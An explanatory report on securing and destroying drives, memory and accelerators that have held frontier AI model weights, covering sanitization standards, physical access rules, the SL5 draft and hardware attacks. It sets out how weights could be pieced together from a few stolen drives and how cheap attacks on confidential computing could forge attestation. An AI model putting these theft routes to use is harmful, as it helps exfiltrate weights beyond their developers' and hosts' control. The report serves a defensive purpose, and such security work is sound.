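# Physical custody and destruction of hardware that has held frontier AI model weights

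## Weights, storage parts and the rules that apply

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models of its day. Training produces its weights, a large file of numbers, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model. The companies that train such models mostly run them in data centres they choose, but a government agency with classified work, or a business with strict rules about where its data may go, may want the model on machines inside its own building. The weights are then stored on drives and memory chips that the company that trained the model may have no right to touch. Physical custody of those machines is control over who can reach, open, remove or replace them. Destruction matters because parts can leave the building when drives fail, leases run out or projects lose their funding, and a part that held the weights may still hold them.

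### How the weights reach the accelerators

A hypothetical site holds a model with one trillion weights at one byte each, so the file is 1 terabyte. The site has 180 servers with four accelerators each, or 720 accelerators in total. An accelerator is a processor built for AI computation, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), on a board with its own memory. Each server also has eight drives, and a shared storage system has another 160, so the site has 1,600 drives in total.

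The file first arrives on the shared storage, either over a network link or on a drive carried by a courier. Each server can then copy it to its own drives to avoid fetching a terabyte over the network at every restart. When the model starts, the server reads the file from its drives into main memory and passes it over an internal connection to the accelerators. The accelerators hold the weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the accelerator chip. The weights stay there while the model is in service, because the accelerator has to read them again for every piece of text it produces. The software splits the file between accelerators, so each holds 250 gigabytes if the four in one server share a copy, or 125 gigabytes if the eight in two servers do.

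Reading a file leaves the original in place. With one copy on each server's drives, another in each server's accelerators and one in shared storage, the site has 361 complete copies, not counting anything left in main memory. Main memory and HBM are both dynamic RAM (DRAM), which is volatile, meaning it loses its contents when the power goes off. The drives are non-volatile, so they keep their contents even when unplugged and stored.

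### Why one copy is enough

A thief who has the whole file can run the model without the training data or the computing power used to train it. Software for running models is freely available, the description of the network's layout is usually stored with the weights, and a single server at the hypothetical site is enough to run the model. The stolen copy is exact, and the developer cannot cancel it like a password. The developer's controls on paying users, such as account bans and monitoring of requests, do not apply to it.

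A drive bigger than a terabyte can hold the entire file, so a site that properly destroys 1,599 drives and mislays one may have lost control of the model. Storage software often spreads a file over several drives, and then one stolen drive yields only a fragment. If the eight drives in a server share the file evenly, each holds 125 gigabytes, which is not a working model. But the other 179 servers hold copies of the same file. If they all lay it out in the same way, a thief can assemble a complete set by taking one drive from each of eight servers, choosing a different eighth of the file each time. Encryption helps because the thief then needs the key as well, and destroying the key is one recognised way to sanitize a drive (cryptographic erase).

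### Developer, host and customer

The developer is the company that trained the model, the host is the party that runs the hardware, and the customer is the agency or organisation that uses the model. An agency that runs the model in its own data centre is both host and customer. If a cloud company runs a closed-off facility for an agency, the cloud company is the host.

The developer owns the weights and bears much of the loss if they leak, but the host decides who opens a rack and what happens to a failed drive. At a classified site, the host's own security rules may bar the developer's staff from the room and prohibit used drives from leaving intact. The developer therefore depends on the host to destroy the weights.

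### Clear, purge and destroy

Making stored data unrecoverable is called sanitization. The main American reference on it is Special Publication 800-88 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. Its second revision, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), defines sanitization as a process that makes access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort". A laboratory may therefore still be able to recover data from a drive that is safe from a curious technician.

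NIST issued a public draft of the revision on 21 July 2025 and withdrew it on 26 September, when the final text came out. The descriptions here of the three methods follow the wording of that draft, by Chandramouli and Hibbard, so a contract should quote the final text instead.

- **Clear** means replacing the data in every location that a user can address, usually by overwriting it with ordinary write commands. It protects against simple recovery through the same interface that any user has.
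- **Purge** makes recovery infeasible even with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques, and leaves the part in a potentially reusable state.
- **Destroy** protects against the same laboratory techniques, and the part can never store data again.

Purge and destroy therefore protect against the same attacker, and the choice between them depends largely on whether anyone wants the part back. Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that a nation-state, for example, has such a laboratory. Clear stops only a much weaker attacker. One gap is that many drives contain more storage than the user can address. The draft's example is a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of physical capacity, of which 900 are available to the user. The other 124 gigabytes would hold about an eighth of the hypothetical weight file. Since states are among the parties with the most reason to want a frontier model, clear alone looks too weak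 for a drive that has held one.

The National Security Agency (NSA) defines sanitization more strictly than NIST does. NSA's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026) requires that sanitization prevent recovery by "any known technique or analysis" and leave the device inoperable. A purged drive that still works therefore meets NIST's definition but not NSA's. NSA makes an exception for DRAM and a few other volatile memories, for which it accepts removal of power even though they still work afterward. A developer who hears from a host that the drives "have been sanitized" should ask which definition the host is using.

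### Which rulebook applies where

NIST writes its security guidelines under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. They do not apply to national security systems unless the officials with policy authority over those systems expressly approve. National security systems are, broadly, those that serve intelligence, cryptology, military command or weapons, or that hold classified information. For other federal systems, FIPS 200, another NIST standard, sets the basic requirement to have a sanitization programme, and SP 800-88 is the guide to running one. Private organisations may use the guide voluntarily, so it binds a commercial host with no federal data only if a contract names it.

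For classified hardware, the usual reference is NSA/CSS Policy Manual 9-12, which NSA reissued on 19 February 2026. (The CSS, or Central Security Service, links NSA with the cryptologic branches of the armed forces.) The manual applies only to "NSA/CSS elements, contractors, and personnel" and to all the storage devices they use. NSA tells individuals outside the agency to ask their local security office about administrative declassification, the owner's decision to treat the remains of a sanitized part as unclassified. It tells other government contractors to follow whichever government body oversees their industrial security.

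Other agencies come to the manual through their own rules. NSA says its guidance accords with rules that include volume 3 of Department of Defense Manual 5200.01, on protecting classified information, and Intelligence Community Standard 500-34, on electronic waste. STIG Viewer's *Classified Material Destruction* (2025) reproduces a defence checklist item on the improper disposal of classified hard drives. The item's references include volume 3 of the defence manual, the industrial security rule at 32 CFR part 117, NIST's SP 800-88, NSA's product lists and Policy Manual 9-12, which is still listed under an older name, the *Storage Device Declassification Manual*. These references are not ranked and can conflict, for instance over a purged drive that still works. On a national security system, the safer reading is that NSA's stricter standard governs, because NIST's guide does not apply there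 by default.

*Standards for security equipment*, a federal regulation in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), limits the destruction of classified information to equipment on an NSA Evaluated Products List, wherever such a list covers the method. It makes transitional allowances for older machines. An agency outside the manual's scope is therefore still bound by NSA's lists when it buys a shredder for classified drives.

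The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) put the industrial security requirements into regulation as 32 CFR part 117, which covers contractors, licensees, grantees and certificate holders who receive or develop classified information. Section 117.15 (eCFR, *Safeguarding classified information*) requires a contractor to destroy classified material according to the disposition instructions in its contract's security specification, and to follow the government-wide rules on destruction and destruction equipment. For further information, the section refers contractors to NSA's media destruction page and to any guidance from their cognizant security agency, the agency that oversees their handling of classified information.

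This rule covers a cloud company that hosts a model on a classified system under contract, and it may also cover the developer if the developer does classified work. But the rule makes contractors responsible for classified information in their own custody or control, so it gives a developer no say over an agency's drives when the model runs in the agency's building. The contract's disposition instructions are a more promising way for the developer to get a say, since the customer can specify there what must happen to every part that held weights.

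### Whether the rules protect the weights

All of these rules depend on the sensitivity of government information, not on what the weights are worth to the developer, so a commercial model does not become classified by being valuable. The distinction hardly matters on a classified system. In the July 2025 draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard tell organisations to assume that media contain information as sensitive as the system they were used in, so a drive that holds only weights is treated like any other classified drive.

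The developer gets less protection when the weights are on an ordinary unclassified system. Agencies rate such systems by the harm that a loss of confidentiality would cause. For data rated moderate, the draft lets the owner of the media accept the risk of using the "clear" method, knowing that a skilled person might recover something. The draft also says that unclassified media need no sanitization if they have never been in a classified system and contain no information marked For Official Use Only, no Privacy Act information and no personally identifiable information. Read literally, this exemption could cover a drive that holds model weights.

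That reading is probably wrong. Elsewhere in the draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard would allow disposal without sanitization only where disclosure would not affect the organisation's mission, damage its assets, or cause financial loss or harm to individuals. They also quote a definition of confidentiality that includes proprietary information. An agency that followed those passages would sanitize the drives. But the mission and assets are the agency's, and the draft's ten example roles, from agency heads to ordinary users, include none for an outside company whose property is on the drives. A developer with a model on an unclassified federal system would do better to have the contract specify purge or destroy as the method than to rely on the agency's rating of its own data.

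### The 2025 and 2026 revisions

The December 2014 edition of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88) had appendices of techniques for particular kinds of media, which people used for reference. The new edition has dropped them. Its release notice describes a shift from hands-on sanitization decisions to a sanitization programme for a whole agency or enterprise. In the draft, such a programme includes named responsibilities, checks on the result, records, and a policy that matches categories of data to minimum methods. Cryptographic erase keeps its own section, but NIST has replaced all other details of techniques and tools with a recommendation to comply with IEEE 2883, NSA specifications, or a standard that the organisation has approved. IEEE 2883 is a storage sanitization standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, first published in 2022.

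As a result, a developer now learns less from the statement "we follow 800-88" than before. Two hosts can both follow it, one using IEEE 2883 and the other NSA's specifications, and treat identical drives quite differently. A developer needs to know the method, the technical standard behind it and the edition of that standard. The edition is easy to get wrong. For example, the draft's reference list cites the December 2020 edition of NSA's *Storage Device Sanitization and Destruction Manual*, which NSA has since reissued.

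Two other changes in the draft matter for hardware that a developer cannot inspect. Chandramouli and Hibbard no longer call for reading back all or a representative sample of a drive's contents after a clear or purge, unless the organisation itself requires it. They also discuss how far a user has to trust the drive's manufacturer, since a built-in sanitize command works only as well as the manufacturer implemented it. According to NIST's release notice, the final version also addresses trust in the manufacturer.

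The 2026 NSA manual still gives a separate procedure for each kind of medium, from paper to solid-state drives. It covers only routine disposal. A separate instruction from the Committee on National Security Systems, CNSSI No. 4004.1, covers emergency destruction, such as when a site is about to fall into hostile hands. NSA publishes new versions of the product lists used with the manual every quarter, so they change more often than the manual itself.

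Neither NSA's manual nor the July 2025 draft of NIST's revision mentions model weights, GPUs or AI accelerators, and neither does NIST's summary of the main changes in the final text. The hardware is still covered, because both documents sort equipment by the kind of memory in it, and an accelerator board has familiar kinds. HBM is DRAM, which NSA lists as solid-state storage, and any flash chip on the board falls into the same group. Neither document gives a procedure for the board as a whole, so the host has to identify each kind of memory on it and look up the rules for each. NSA asks that details of any device the manual does not cover be sent to its Center for Storage Device Sanitization Research.

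## Who controls physical access to the racks

A host can only destroy the parts it still has, and a model may run for years before the host shreds its drives. During that time, people enter the room to install servers, replace failed parts and service the cooling. Whether all 1,600 drives at the hypothetical site are still there when the host comes to destroy them depends largely on who those people are and who lets them in.

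Developers and customers mostly choose between four arrangements. The table shows what is usual in each, although a contract can change almost any of it. A clearance is a government's decision that a person may have access to classified information.

| Arrangement | Who owns the hardware | Who admits people | Who replaces parts | Who needs a clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-owned machine | The government | The agency, or the contractor that runs its site | Site staff, or the manufacturer's technicians under site rules | Anyone who works unescorted near a classified system |
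| Cloud provider's classified region | The provider | The provider, under government accreditation | The provider's staff | The provider's operating staff |
| Provider's disconnected system on the customer's premises | The provider, a reseller or the customer, depending on the product | The customer | Usually the provider or its partner | Whoever the customer's rules specify |
| Commercial data centre | The tenant | The landlord, from the tenant's list | The tenant, or the landlord's technicians on request | Nobody, unless the work is classified |

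### A government-owned machine: Venado at Los Alamos

Venado is a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. The company Triad National Security manages the laboratory for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy. On 30 January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's newest reasoning models on Venado and then move the machine to a classified network, where researchers from the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories would share it. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, OpenAI said it would work with Microsoft to deploy "o1 or another o-series model".

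In May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived at the laboratory with armed security, carrying the weights of the o3 model in locked metal briefcases. The laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet, so someone had to bring the file in by hand. The public account of the delivery comes from *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), a Vox article based on a visit to the laboratory in January 2026.

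OpenAI could decide who handled the weights until the briefcases reached the laboratory. Once staff had copied the file to Venado, the laboratory controlled a copy that OpenAI could not remove by itself. Keating does not report what happened to the storage devices in the briefcases. If the laboratory kept them, they belong on the list of parts to destroy.

Vox dates the move to the classified network to August 2025, but the exact date is slightly uncertain. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said only that Venado had moved "earlier this year" and was now running o3, and NNSA (2025) published nearly the same text. According to Keating, researchers first used the model for a wide range of science, and the laboratory then moved the machine so that they could use it for weapons research. If that order is right, the weights spent up to about three months on an unclassified machine.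 The laboratory would presumably have handled a drive that failed in June under its rules for unclassified equipment, and one that failed in September under much stricter rules, even if both held the same file.

The laboratory says Venado has 2,560 Grace Hopper chips, each of which joins a processor to a GPU, and 920 chips with processors only. (Vox's figure of 3,480 is the sum of the two.) Venado therefore has about three and a half times as many accelerators as the hypothetical site, which has 720. It stands in a 44,000-square-foot room with five other supercomputers and space for two more, so people working on the others may pass its cabinets. The laboratory let Keating see Venado but did not let him put questions to the model.

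Keating says supercomputers last around three to five years on average, down from five to six. Neither he nor the laboratory gives a retirement date for Venado, but it went into service in 2024, so a typical lifespan would end between 2027 and 2029. By then o3 will be several generations old, and its theft would harm OpenAI much less than in 2025. That may not be true of any newer model the laboratory installs in the meantime.

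The laboratory, NNSA and Keating have publicly described the delivery, the model, the hardware and the users, but not who must delete the weights, who will destroy the drives, or whether OpenAI will receive any record of it. The contract may specify all of this. Venado now supports nuclear weapons research on a classified network, so the laboratory will probably destroy its drives instead of wiping them for reuse. It would do so to protect weapons data, and would have no obvious need to involve OpenAI.

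### Classified cloud regions

An agency can rent computing from a cloud company instead of buying a supercomputer. The large American providers run separate data centres for classified work, where they control both the buildings and the machines.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes its Top Secret cloud as having "complete physical and network isolation" and round-the-clock support from cleared US citizens. When it opened a second region for data classified as Secret, AWS (2025) said that it designs, builds and operates the data centres to comply with Intelligence Community Directives, the rules that bind American intelligence agencies. AWS has also advertised for a director to run data-centre operations, network deployment and physical security across all its air-gapped regions, which have no connection to outside networks. Amazon's *Data Center Infrastructure and Network Operations*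 describes cleared staff who look after a network from design to daily running. The person who pulls a failed drive from a rack in an air-gapped region is therefore most likely an Amazon employee with a clearance.

Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models in its own government cloud and offers them at both Secret and Top Secret levels. Its partnership with OpenAI does not give OpenAI's engineers a right to enter a classified Microsoft building. Staff at the agency using the models usually do not need to enter either, because they use them over a classified network.

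Public sources do not always make clear which security standards a data center meets. DCD's *Microsoft launches Azure Government Top Secret for US national security contracts*, a trade-press report, presents compliance with ICD 705, the intelligence community's standard for secure facilities, as setting the Top Secret service apart from Microsoft's other offerings. But Microsoft's *Azure Government Secret accredited at DoD IL6, ICD 503* claims ICD 705 facilities for the Secret service too, and adds that cleared US citizens operate it. A developer who cares about the standard should ask which buildings will hold its weights and what accreditation each has.

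One advantage of cloud companies as hosts is that the same trained staff can follow the same procedure at every site. But these companies also have a reason to keep hardware in service, because a provider that has finished with one customer's model will want to use the accelerators, and perhaps the drives, for the next customer. If the developer wants the drives destroyed, it should settle who pays for them before the model is installed.

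### Disconnected systems on the customer's premises

A provider can also install its system in the customer's own building, with no link to the provider's network. The customer then controls who enters the building, but another company often controls the machines.

Google sells Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, a system installed at the customer's site. According to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, Google first surveys the site for space, power and cooling, then sends a plan to a hardware company, which ships complete racks to the customer. The software arrives on a portable device such as an external hard drive or a thumb drive. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped frequently asked questions* says that customers cannot supply their own hardware and that either Google or a trusted partner can manage the system. It lists Proximus, a telecommunications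 company, as the partner for Belgium and Luxembourg. Customers can have a say in the operators' citizenship and clearances, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*.

A technician who replaces a part in one of these racks could therefore work for Google, the hardware company or the local partner. The customer decides whether to let the technician in, but may not know enough about the system to judge what they are doing.

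Ownership varies even within this product line. In April 2025 Google Cloud announced that its Gemini models would run on NVIDIA's Blackwell generation of AI servers, which customers could buy through Google or through their preferred suppliers. This appears to conflict with the rule against customers bringing their own hardware, unless the rule only requires Google to approve the equipment. In either case, the buyer may own drives and accelerators that have held Google's weights.

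The American company Cirrascale sells Gemini on a single disconnected server. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, told VentureBeat that Cirrascale or the customer owns the machine and that it is "completely outside of Google" (*Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, 2026). Microsoft's Azure Local also runs on the customer's own hardware, including at air-gapped sites, so an agency can own the racks, guard the room and carry out the repairs itself.

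Under the AI Factories offer, AWS installs and manages the equipment, and the customer provides the space and electrical power (AWS, 2025). Each installation serves a single customer or a group that the customer trusts. AWS also tells customers that they can use leading models without negotiating separate agreements with the model providers. This could leave a model's developer without a contract with the customer, who controls access to the site. Any terms on access or destruction would then have to be in the developer's contract with AWS, and AWS would have to pass them on to the customer.

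Google is more specific about the end of a deployment for a much smaller product, a portable appliance of about 100 pounds that two people can carry. Google Cloud says that its operators install the system before delivery and securely wipe it when the customer returns it. The AI tools it lists for the appliance are for translation, speech and reading text from images, so the appliance would not hold a frontier model, but the same division of work could suit hardware that does. The weak point is the time between delivery and return, because the wipe does not protect anything copied off the appliance before it comes back. Google Cloud's *Shared responsibility model* says that customers receive credentials for the operating system of the underlying servers and can keep the disk-encryption keys in their own key store.

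### Commercial data centres

In an ordinary commercial data centre, a landlord supplies the building, power, cooling and guards, and tenants bring their own servers, an arrangement called colocation. The tenant normally owns the hardware and gives the landlord a list of people to admit. It can send its own staff to replace parts or pay the landlord's technicians to do so. Several tenants may share a hall, with a locked cage around each one's racks, and the landlord usually needs some way into the cages in case of a fire or a leak. People who enter need a security clearance only if the work is classified.

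A developer that rents the space itself has more control than in any other arrangement described here. It can choose who opens the racks, keep its own inventory and watch its drives go through the shredder. If the customer or a smaller cloud company rents the space instead, the developer again depends on someone else, but without the guards, vetting and destruction rules of a classified site. Most of the access rules below, like NIST's guide, bind a private host only through a contract.

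### How secure facilities control entry

Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), which dates from 2010, governs sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the rooms and buildings where people handle especially restricted intelligence. DCD describes strict rules on construction, physical security features and checks on staff. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) summarise the directive and its supporting standards in more detail in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, because they want to apply a version of them to AI companies.

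The walls, floor and ceiling of a secure facility must form one continuous barrier, with no gaps around ducts or cables. Sensors cover every way in, and motion detectors cover the space inside. Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if staff lock everything in approved containers before leaving, and within five minutes if material stays in the open. Staff can't lock a rack of running servers in a container, so a data hall would presumably fall under the five-minute rule.

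Five minutes is enough to take a drive, since in many servers a drive slides out of the front without tools. An intruder would still have to get through the outer fence and locked doors, then get out past the guards. Someone allowed in the room has a much easier task, because no alarm goes off. Escorts, entry logs and two-person rules are meant to guard against theft by people with access.

An escort is a cleared person who stays with an uncleared visitor the whole time. Escorts allow a manufacturer's technician or an engineer from the developer to work in a room they could not enter alone. The escort has to know what to watch for, because someone who cannot tell a failed drive from a failed power supply may not notice if the technician takes the drive.

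An entry log records who came in and when they left, but not what they were carrying. To find out whether a drive is missing, the host has to compare the serial numbers in the racks with its inventory, preferably soon after each visit. If it waits until the site closes three years later, it will have hundreds of visits to investigate.

Under a two-person rule, nobody is alone with the equipment, so a thief needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, has a similar rule requiring two people to approve certain computer commands, and it advises organisations to consider rotating that duty to make collusion harder. It makes sense to rotate the people who work together at the racks for the same reason.

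These rules also apply to the developer's staff. A developer can employ cleared engineers, and at some sites that may be its only way to take part in installation or repairs, but those engineers have no right to take a drive away.

### The SL5 draft

The SL5 draft is an attempt to adapt ICD 705 and other high-security rules to AI companies. SL5 means Security Level 5, the highest of five levels that researchers at the RAND Corporation proposed in 2024 for protecting model weights. The SL5 Task Force, a project of the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, released version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026. The standard is designed to defend against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. The task force says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice at frontier AI organisations does not reach SL5.

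Thiergart and colleagues divide a site into Red Zones, where protected information may be present, and Black Zones, which have no network path to it. Red Zones follow the ICD 705 construction rules. Every entrance is a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that stops one person from following another in. The Red Zones contain Weight Enclaves, isolated groups of machines with direct access to the weights, and each enclave has to be in a single building. A hardware limit on outgoing data would make copying a model over the network impractically slow, and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media.

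The draft replaces government clearances with five sensitivity levels for staff. Only people at the top level, called custodians, may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Custodians fill in a disclosure form modelled on the government's own, go through interviews with verified references, accept restrictions on what they do after leaving the job, and are screened again every 13 months. Everyone else, including vendors and staff one level below, must have a custodian with them at all times, and the site must log everything they do. At least one custodian must take part in any operation on the weights that needs two approvals.

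Thiergart and colleagues also require two authorised people to be present "at all times". This is expensive if it means round-the-clock staffing rather than two people whenever anyone is inside. Staffing two posts for 168 hours a week takes 336 hours, or more than eight full-time custodians on 40-hour weeks, not counting holiday cover. The hypothetical site would need that many whether it held one rack or all 180 servers.

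Government officials accredit a SCIF, but the draft lets the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify that a Red Zone meets the standard. The draft lists as an open question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. There is good reason to doubt that it does, because an officer who refuses to certify a building may delay an important model, and the company that wants the model pays that officer's salary. The draft also questions whether private vetting is good enough and suggests that companies may need the government's help with it.

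The draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires accelerators in Weight Enclaves to be protected against tampering. The protection must cover the computing cores and memory where data is unencrypted, as well as the small security chip that stores the keys. The draft does not specify a mechanism, but suggests that an accelerator could erase its sensitive data when it detects tampering. For one of the tamper-protection controls, the draft reproduces NIST's text, which lists disposal among the stages of a system's life, but the draft's own guidance on that control names only design, manufacturing and integration.

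The rest of the draft also has little on disposal. It takes controls from ten of the families in SP 800-53, including access control, personnel security and physical protection, but none from the media protection family, where NIST puts the sanitization of storage. This is probably because version 0.1 is a partial standard for measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and a company can buy equipment to destroy drives much later. The complete version will build on Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems with data up to Secret, and on the high-security baselines behind it, which already include media controls. Until then, a contract that asks for "SL5" does not specify what should happen to a used drive. The encrypted media that carry large transfers between enclaves will also need to be destroyed eventually.

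Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft for networks on which AI companies develop, train and internally deploy models, so the custodians and the certifying officer would normally work for the developer. At an agency's site or in a cloud company's classified region, the host has its own guards, clearances and accrediting officials, and is unlikely to give control of them to an outside company's security officer. A developer could more realistically ask for particular rules from the draft in the contract, such as continuous escorts for vendors and two people at every open rack.

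### Why encryption on the chip does not replace custody

Confidential computing, which some vendors offer, is another way to protect weights in a building that the developer does not control. The processor keeps a program and its data in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts what it writes to main memory. It can also produce a signed statement identifying the hardware and the software running on it, which is called attestation. A developer can send the weights encrypted and release the key only after checking that statement. An administrator who logs in to the server should then be unable to read the weights.

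Confidential computing helps protect the weights from a dishonest or careless administrator. It also makes a stolen drive less useful, if the server stores the weights only in encrypted form and the key never leaves the protected hardware. VentureBeat's article on the Cirrascale server describes a model that vanishes when someone pulls the plug. That requires that no drive holds a readable copy, and it also depends on what happens to accelerator memory when power goes off, which needs separate treatment. Vendors also do not always focus on the developer's interests. NVIDIA promotes confidential computing for Gemini on customers' premises as protection for user prompts and fine-tuning data, which are mainly the customer's secrets.

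The larger difficulty is that the accelerator has to work on unencrypted numbers, which Thiergart and colleagues say makes its computing cores an attractive target for physical attack. They also say that NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators rely on a protected environment in the server's main processor for memory isolation and code checks, so a weakness in that processor can also undermine the accelerator. They note that commercial threat models, the vendors' descriptions of which attacks a product should withstand, exclude physical attacks altogether.

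Two attacks published in 2025 show why that exclusion matters. *Battering RAM* (De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) broke the memory protections of Intel and AMD server processors with a device that cost about $50. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) extracted secret keys from newer Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing under $1,000. An attacker with such keys can forge attestation statements that make an unprotected machine appear protected. *TEE.fail* showed that this also undermines NVIDIA's confidential computing, which depends on the main processor. A developer who trusted a forged statement could send the decryption key for its weights straight to the attacker.

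Both attacks require physical access to a server, and neither team reported stealing a frontier model. Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks are outside the scope of what these products protect against, and AMD said it had no plans to release a fix for TEE.fail. That is consistent with what the companies had promised, but it leaves the chip's security dependent on who can enter the room. The equipment is too cheap for its price to deter anyone who can get to a server, so a host has to control who can spend time alone with one.

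Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that control their own memory isolation, prove their identity without relying on the main processor, and resist tampering wherever data is unencrypted. They say such features take years to develop and that buyers have to raise them with chip companies while a chip is still being designed. Even an accelerator that met all these requirements could attest only to its own condition, so the developer could not use it to find out whether a technician had left with a drive that held a readable copy of the same weights.

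## Listing every part that has held weights

A host uses the same inventory to notice missing drives and to decide what to erase or destroy later, so it won't schedule the destruction of a part that isn't listed. In the July 2025 draft of NIST's guide, Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that organisations know where their information is, and warn that those that don't will probably lose control of some media.

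The safest rule is to list every storage part that has ever been in a machine with access to the weights, even if no one can show that the weights reached it. Software often copies data from one part to another without the operators noticing, so a list of only the parts known to have held the weights would be incomplete.

### From the delivery drive to the accelerators

NVIDIA's *Air-Gap Deployment* explains how to move a model onto a network with no internet connection. The instructions are for NVIDIA's own model-running software. A frontier developer may use different tools, but the steps are probably similar. Staff download the model to a cache on a connected machine and turn the cached files into a directory called a model store. They can then pack the directory into an archive, copy the archive to a portable drive and unpack it on the isolated network.

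The guide has no step for deleting the copies this leaves behind. If nobody deletes anything, there can be six copies before the model is first used: three on the connected machine, one on the portable drive, and two on the isolated machine, which has both the archive and the unpacked files. The isolated machine is often a staging server, where staff scan and check the file before passing it to shared storage. Both machines and the portable drive belong on the inventory. The connected machine is easy to miss because it may be in another building or belong to the developer.

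The servers then need access to the file. *Parallelism and Scaling*, from the documentation of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, gives the options of putting a copy on every server or keeping the model on a file system that all the servers can reach. Even with the second option, local caching can put weights on the servers' own drives. According to NVIDIA's *Storage*, which covers its DGX GB200 servers, the system can save a copy of data on local drives the first time it reads the data from shared storage.

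An administrator has to configure this caching feature, but after that it is "transparent to users and applications". An engineer who has never copied the model to a server could therefore mistakenly tell an auditor, in good faith, that the server's drives hold no weights. The host should check whether a caching service is running now or has run in the past.

Weights can also move from the accelerators back to the server's main memory. vLLM's *Sleep Mode* describes a setting that does this while the model is idle, so main memory can hold weights long after the model has loaded.

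### The drives at the hypothetical site

The site's servers resemble NVIDIA's GB300 servers. *Appendix B*, an NVIDIA specification for GB300 systems, lists four accelerators and eight 4-terabyte cache drives per server. Eighteen of these servers fit in a rack, so the site's 180 servers would fill ten racks. They have 1,440 cache drives, and the 160 drives in shared storage bring the total to 1,600.

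Each cache drive has nearly four times the space needed for the 1-terabyte file. If the shared-storage drives are also bigger than a terabyte, as most data-centre drives now are, each of the 1,600 drives could hold a complete copy. NVIDIA's design also gives every server a 2-terabyte boot drive for the operating system, which could hold the whole file too. These 180 boot drives are not among the 1,600, so the site would have 1,780 drives to account for.

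The number of drives that hold a complete copy is probably much smaller. NVIDIA sets up the cache drives in its GB200 servers as one RAID 0 volume, which spreads each file across all the drives. With the same setup, each of the eight drives in a server at the site would hold 125 gigabytes of the copy. In shared storage, a copy spread evenly over 160 drives would put 6.25 gigabytes on each, ignoring any extra copies kept in case a drive fails.

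An administrator may have tested the model on a single drive before setting up a volume spanning several drives, and that drive would look no different afterwards. Unless the host has reliable records of how it configured each drive throughout its life, it should assume that any drive big enough for the whole weights file has held all of it.

### The share in each accelerator

vLLM's documentation describes two ways of dividing a large model. Tensor parallelism splits every layer of the network among several accelerators, and pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different groups of accelerators. For a model that needs more than one server, vLLM recommends the first method within each server and the second between servers.

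If one copy at the hypothetical site runs on eight accelerators, four in each of two servers, each server holds half of the layers and each accelerator holds a quarter of that half, which is 125 gigabytes, or 12.5% of the weights. The site's 720 accelerators can then run 90 copies.

Published specifications differ on whether a copy needs eight accelerators. NVIDIA's appendix gives the four in a GB300 server 720 gigabytes of memory in total, which is too little for the file. Dell (2025), in a technical guide to its version of the server, gives 288 gigabytes per accelerator, or 1,152 for four. One server could then hold a complete copy, with 152 gigabytes left for the text the model is processing. NVIDIA's *Multi-Node Deployment* advises splitting a copy across servers only when it does not fit in one. If Dell's figure is right, the site might therefore run 180 copies, with 250 gigabytes of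 the file in each accelerator. The host should record the memory size that the installed hardware reports and how the software divided the model.

Equal shares are also a simplification. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer has many alternative blocks but uses only a few for any piece of text. vLLM can split these blocks among the accelerators while each accelerator keeps its own copy of the attention layers, which relate words to one another. If the attention layers took up 50 gigabytes of the file, each of eight accelerators would hold those 50 plus an eighth of the other 950, or about 169 gigabytes.

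| Part | Number | Capacity | Weights held in normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-storage drives | 160 | Assumed to be over 1 TB each | 6.25 GB each if spread evenly |
| Cache drives | 1,440 | 4 TB each | 125 GB each under RAID 0 |
| Boot drives | 180, in addition to the 1,600 | 2 TB each | None, unless software or staff put them there |
| Main memory | 180 servers | About 1 TB per server | Some or most of a copy during loading |
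| Accelerators | 720 | 180 or 288 GB each, depending on the source | 125 GB each if eight share a copy |

### Copies that people forget

Backups are the most obvious omission, since they may be on tape or in another building. A backup made in the first month can outlast every later deletion at the site. Storage systems also take snapshots, which preserve a volume as it was at a given moment. After the model file is deleted, its contents stay on the drives for as long as a snapshot refers to them. The draft by Chandramouli and Hibbard makes the location of backups optional on a sanitization record, but a developer should ask for it when the record covers model weights.

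Inference software can take a different kind of snapshot that captures a model already running. NVIDIA's *Snapshotting GPU Workers* describes saving the state of a program after it has loaded a model, so that later copies can start from that state in about ten seconds instead of a minute. NVIDIA says the saved state includes the contents of accelerator memory, so it would normally include weights. The company calls the feature an early prototype and gives results for programs that use one accelerator, so the hypothetical site could not yet rely on it for a terabyte model. If the site adopted something similar, a search of its drives for the model's file name could miss the snapshots.

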